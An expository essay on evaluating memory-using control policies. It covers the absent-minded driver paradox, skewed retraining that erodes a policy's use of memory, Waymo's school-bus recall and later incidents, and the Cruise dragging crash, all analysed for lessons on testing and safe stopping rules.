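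One policy has a gate that switches its memory off when memory doesn't help. In a pushing task, memory was off 58% of the time. On tasks that require memory, this policy's average success rate was 30.1% higher than that of policies with a plain long history. On tasks that need no memory, a policy with 120 steps of plain history did significantly worse than policies with 16 steps or none.

The success rate leaves out misses made while the policy is adapting, because an episode counted as a success if the last three pushes landed in the area, even if the first three missed. A robot that handled glassware this way might break something each time the surface changed. An evaluator should report the success rate for each attempt separately. The friction also stayed constant within an episode and always lay between 0.005 and 0.015, so the results don't show how well the policy would work on a much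 rougher surface or on one that gets wet halfway through. A tester can check the effect of a mid-episode change by altering the friction after the third attempt and counting how many more attempts the policy needs to recover.

### When reconsidering makes a good plan worse

A policy that adapts through memory still follows a plan fixed in advance. A developer might instead let it replan at each step, choosing what then seems best. If the model is right, the memory is sufficient and the observations are familiar, replanning can't improve on the best fixed plan. With too little memory, replanning can make the result worse.

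Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver shows how. The driver is going home at night along a motorway with two exits. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. The exits look the same, and a driver who reaches one can't remember whether there was another before it. A plan therefore consists of a single number p, the probability of continuing at any exit, and its score is

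4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best choice is p = 2/3, which scores 4/3.

Now suppose the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under this plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the chance that this is the first exit is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3), or 0.6. Treating that figure as fixed, the driver looks for the best probability q of continuing from here on:

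0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q)

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But a driver who reasons this way does so at both exits, and a whole journey with q = 1/3 is worth only 1. If the driver keeps repeating the calculation with an updated chance of being at the first exit, q settles at 4/9. A whole journey is then worth about 1.19, which is still less than under the original plan.

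The driver's wish to change the plan looks paradoxical because the driver learned nothing unexpected by reaching an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the calculation behind this wish contains a mistake. It lets the driver choose for both exits at once, but a driver at one exit controls only the action there and must take the action at the other exit as given.

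Suppose the driver will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If this is the first exit, continuing is worth 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, which is 2 more than leaving. If it is the second, continuing is worth 3 less than leaving. The average gain from continuing is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry show that the best plan always passes this check. In some problems worse plans pass it too, so the check can't replace planning beforehand.

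Evaluators can make the driver's mistake if they compare two versions of a policy by restarting each from random moments in the old version's logs. For the driver, 60% of those moments would be at the first exit and 40% at the second. The old version would average 1.6 and the new one 1.8, so the evaluators would deploy the new version even though it is worse over a whole journey. Comparing versions on complete episodes is safer. For the driver, an even better remedy would be one bit of memory to tell the exits apart, which would raise the score to 4.

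### What further training can erase

Sometimes a policy's plan is wrong for the place where it is used, and the policy needs new parameters. Deployment records can supply the data for retraining, but they contain far more examples of common situations than of rare ones. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, shows that training on such data can weaken a policy's use of its memory while its usual score stays high.

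The main experiment resembles a T-maze, with distractions between the cue and the final choice. Galozy measures how much the cue still matters at that choice by

d = Σₐ |π(a | o, cue 1) − π(a | o, cue 2)|

where o is the last observation and π gives the probability of each action a. If the policy always acts differently after the two cues, d is 2. If the cue makes no difference, d is 0.

The recurrent policies trained with both cues equally common until d exceeded 1.90, then continued training with one cue more common than the other. The table shows averages over ten runs.

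| Share of episodes with the commoner cue | d after further training |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.94 |
| 80% | 1.91 |
| 90% | 1.85 |
| 95% | 1.74 |
| 96.5% | 1.52 |
| 98% | 1.37 |

When the common cue appeared in 98% of episodes, the policy's score stayed close to the best possible under the training frequencies but fell when the frequencies were reversed. The usual score could hardly have revealed this damage, because only 2% of episodes contain the rare cue. If there are two possible actions and the policy still handles the common cue perfectly, a d of 1.37 means it handles the rare cue correctly about 68% of the time, which lowers overall success by just 0.6 percentage points.

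Galozy also proves a condition under which such erosion must occur. Training on the common cue may push the parameters towards making the two responses more alike, with a strength of at least k, while training on the rare cue can push back with a strength of at most L. A small training step then reduces d whenever the rare cue's share δ is low enough:

δ < k ÷ (k + L)

If L is 19 times k, any share below 5% is low enough. Galozy doesn't establish how often training on the common cue pushes in this direction, so the proof doesn't imply that every retrained policy will lose its memory skills.

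The experiments are small, and the further training differed from the original training in more than the frequency of the cues. For example, it gave a smaller reward for the final action. But the reward was also smaller in the runs with a 60% share, where the policies kept responding to the cue, so the skew probably caused the loss of response in the other runs. Larger networks did not prevent this loss. With 32, 64 and 128 hidden units, d ended at 1.35, 1.42 and 1.27.

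Averaging several policies can have a similar effect. If one policy turns left after a blue cue and right after a red one, and another does the opposite, an equal mixture of their action probabilities ignores the cue. Galozy proves that a mixture's d can't exceed the weighted average of the original policies' d values. In a small grid world, a policy that looked for the hidden goal's location before choosing a route had a d of 2, one that always took the same route had 0, and a majority vote had 1. The fixed-route policy scored well when its route was correct in 90% of episodes and badly when it was correct in 10%. The proof covers mixtures of action probabilities, but developers often average the networks' parameters instead, which could do more or less damage.

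A developer should therefore repeat the memory tests after every retraining or merger, presenting rare and common cues equally often and scoring each separately. In Galozy's experiments, d began to fall before the policy did noticeably worse on the rare cue, so a drop in d may also be an early warning.

### A repair that a regulator is still examining

Changing one part of a policy can also expose a fault in another part. Waymo's driverless cars had long-standing features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. Those cars drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still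 out.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix that prioritizes staying stopped over getting out of the way. In December it filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

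In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished the update. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused these later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the total number confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

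Even if most incidents came after the update, the update didn't necessarily fail. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, and about 35 school weeks passed between the update and the query. If the regulator's count covers that whole period, the weekly rate could have fallen by 70% and most incidents would still have come after the update. To judge the update, an evaluator needs the number of encounters with stopped school buses before and after it, and the cause of each violation.

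### When the helper gives the wrong answer

In at least one incident after the update, the car asked for help. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

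Asking was a sensible response to uncertainty, but a human answer is also an observation that can be wrong. Suppose a car is 90% sure that the signals are active and the assistant answers correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active should be

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

That is far too high for the car to drive past boarding children. The car should ask again or wait for the bus to leave. An evaluation of the whole system should therefore include the assistants, working with the video quality, delays and workload they will have in use. It should also check what the policy does when an assistant's answer contradicts the car's sensors.

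### When a stopping rule raises the score

Stopping has a cost too. In the two-door problem, suppose a share s of the buildings is noisy and a detector checks each building before the policy starts. It misses a share m of the noisy buildings and raises a false alarm in a share f of the quiet ones. Stopping scores 0, so each noisy building it catches saves 4.43 points, while each false alarm gives up 5.16. The rule raises the average score only if

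s × (1 − m) × 4.43 > (1 − s) × f × 5.16

If 5% of buildings are noisy and the detector misses a tenth of them, its false-alarm rate must be below about 4% for it to raise the average score. A detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would lower the average from 4.68 to 4.39, although it catches nearly all the noisy buildings. If each failure lost ten times as many points, false alarms in up to about 40% of quiet buildings would be acceptable. An evaluator therefore needs to know how common failures are and how many points they lose, as well as how well the detector finds them.

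The calculation also assumes that stopping is safe and that the detector finishes before any harm occurs. Leaving both doors shut is always safe in the listening problem, but on a road, the action meant to bring a car to safety can injure someone.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs such a case from reports commissioned by Cruise, a driverless-taxi company. One of its cars was crossing a junction in San Francisco at night beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

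| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing ahead, and the Cruise car keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −2.0 | The car loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane 21.5 feet ahead, while there is still time to brake and avoid her |
| −0.3 | The car correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
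| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it slows down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

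The designers had decided in advance that after some collisions the car would pull over and reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The car misread the collision and began pulling over 0.05 seconds after stopping, which left no time for further evidence to correct the mistake.

The car had plenty of evidence. It had tracked a pedestrian a few feet away almost until the impact, and its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, was less useful because the car's body blocked much of its view of her.

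Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. If it had stayed where it stopped, they would have connected about three seconds later.

The investigations only partly explain why the system behaved this way. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people for the report that Cruise (2024) released, but it examined what the company had told regulators, not the safety of the cars. The engineering firm Exponent separately identified no hardware or software failure, though it found that a mapping error had contributed to the decision to move. Koopman points out that a system can be dangerous even when none of its parts has broken, so a test that checked only whether each component met its specification might have passed this car.

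### Why pulling over is not a safe default

Koopman notes that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, is only a stable stopped condition, and that reaching it may require a movement that is riskier than staying still. After a collision, situations vary widely, and people may be lying where the sensors can't detect them. Koopman therefore argues that a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it. If it can't, it should wait for a remote assistant.

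The main objection to keeping a car stopped is that it can block traffic and emergency crews. Cruise had already been heavily criticised for stranded cars, and Koopman suggests this pressure may have influenced the design. The objection is strong when a car merely can't determine what to do on an empty street, but much weaker after a collision, when a short wait could prevent a serious injury. Staying still can also be dangerous, such as on a railway crossing, so the rule needs exceptions that the car can detect reliably.

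The wheel-slip response shows that a failure detector can help without identifying the cause of the failure. The car never recognised that someone was underneath it, but it did detect that it wasn't moving normally. Without this response, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. But the car still took two seconds to enter the degraded mode after the wheel spun, and another three to stop. For a physical system, the evaluator should measure how often the detector works, and also how far the machine moves and how much harm it can do before it stops.

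The evaluator also has to test how each emergency response behaves after a wrong reading. In a simulator, the evaluator could put a person under the car, force the classification "side impact" and see whether any other signal keeps the car from moving, then repeat the test with every other combination of true situation and classification. If a single wrong classification can cause severe harm, the response needs an independent check before the car moves, even if that error was rare in ordinary testing.

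### Keeping the policy out of conditions it handles badly

When developers know that a policy fails in a certain condition, they can restrict where it operates while they work on a repair. In May, Waymo reported a fault that could let its cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). It had no finished remedy, but it had already made interim operational changes for all 3,791 affected systems on 20 April (Waymo, 2026). In June, it reported that some cars could enter closed motorway construction zones and keep driving at speed. A second notice from NHTSA (2026) lists an interim change of scope while Waymo develops a remedy.

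A restriction works only if the operator can tell in time when it applies. If the policy has failed to respond properly to water, the operator needs another source of information, such as weather warnings or reports from other drivers. A tester can compare past warnings with the times when roads flooded to see how often a car would have been on a flooded road before the operator knew to keep it away.
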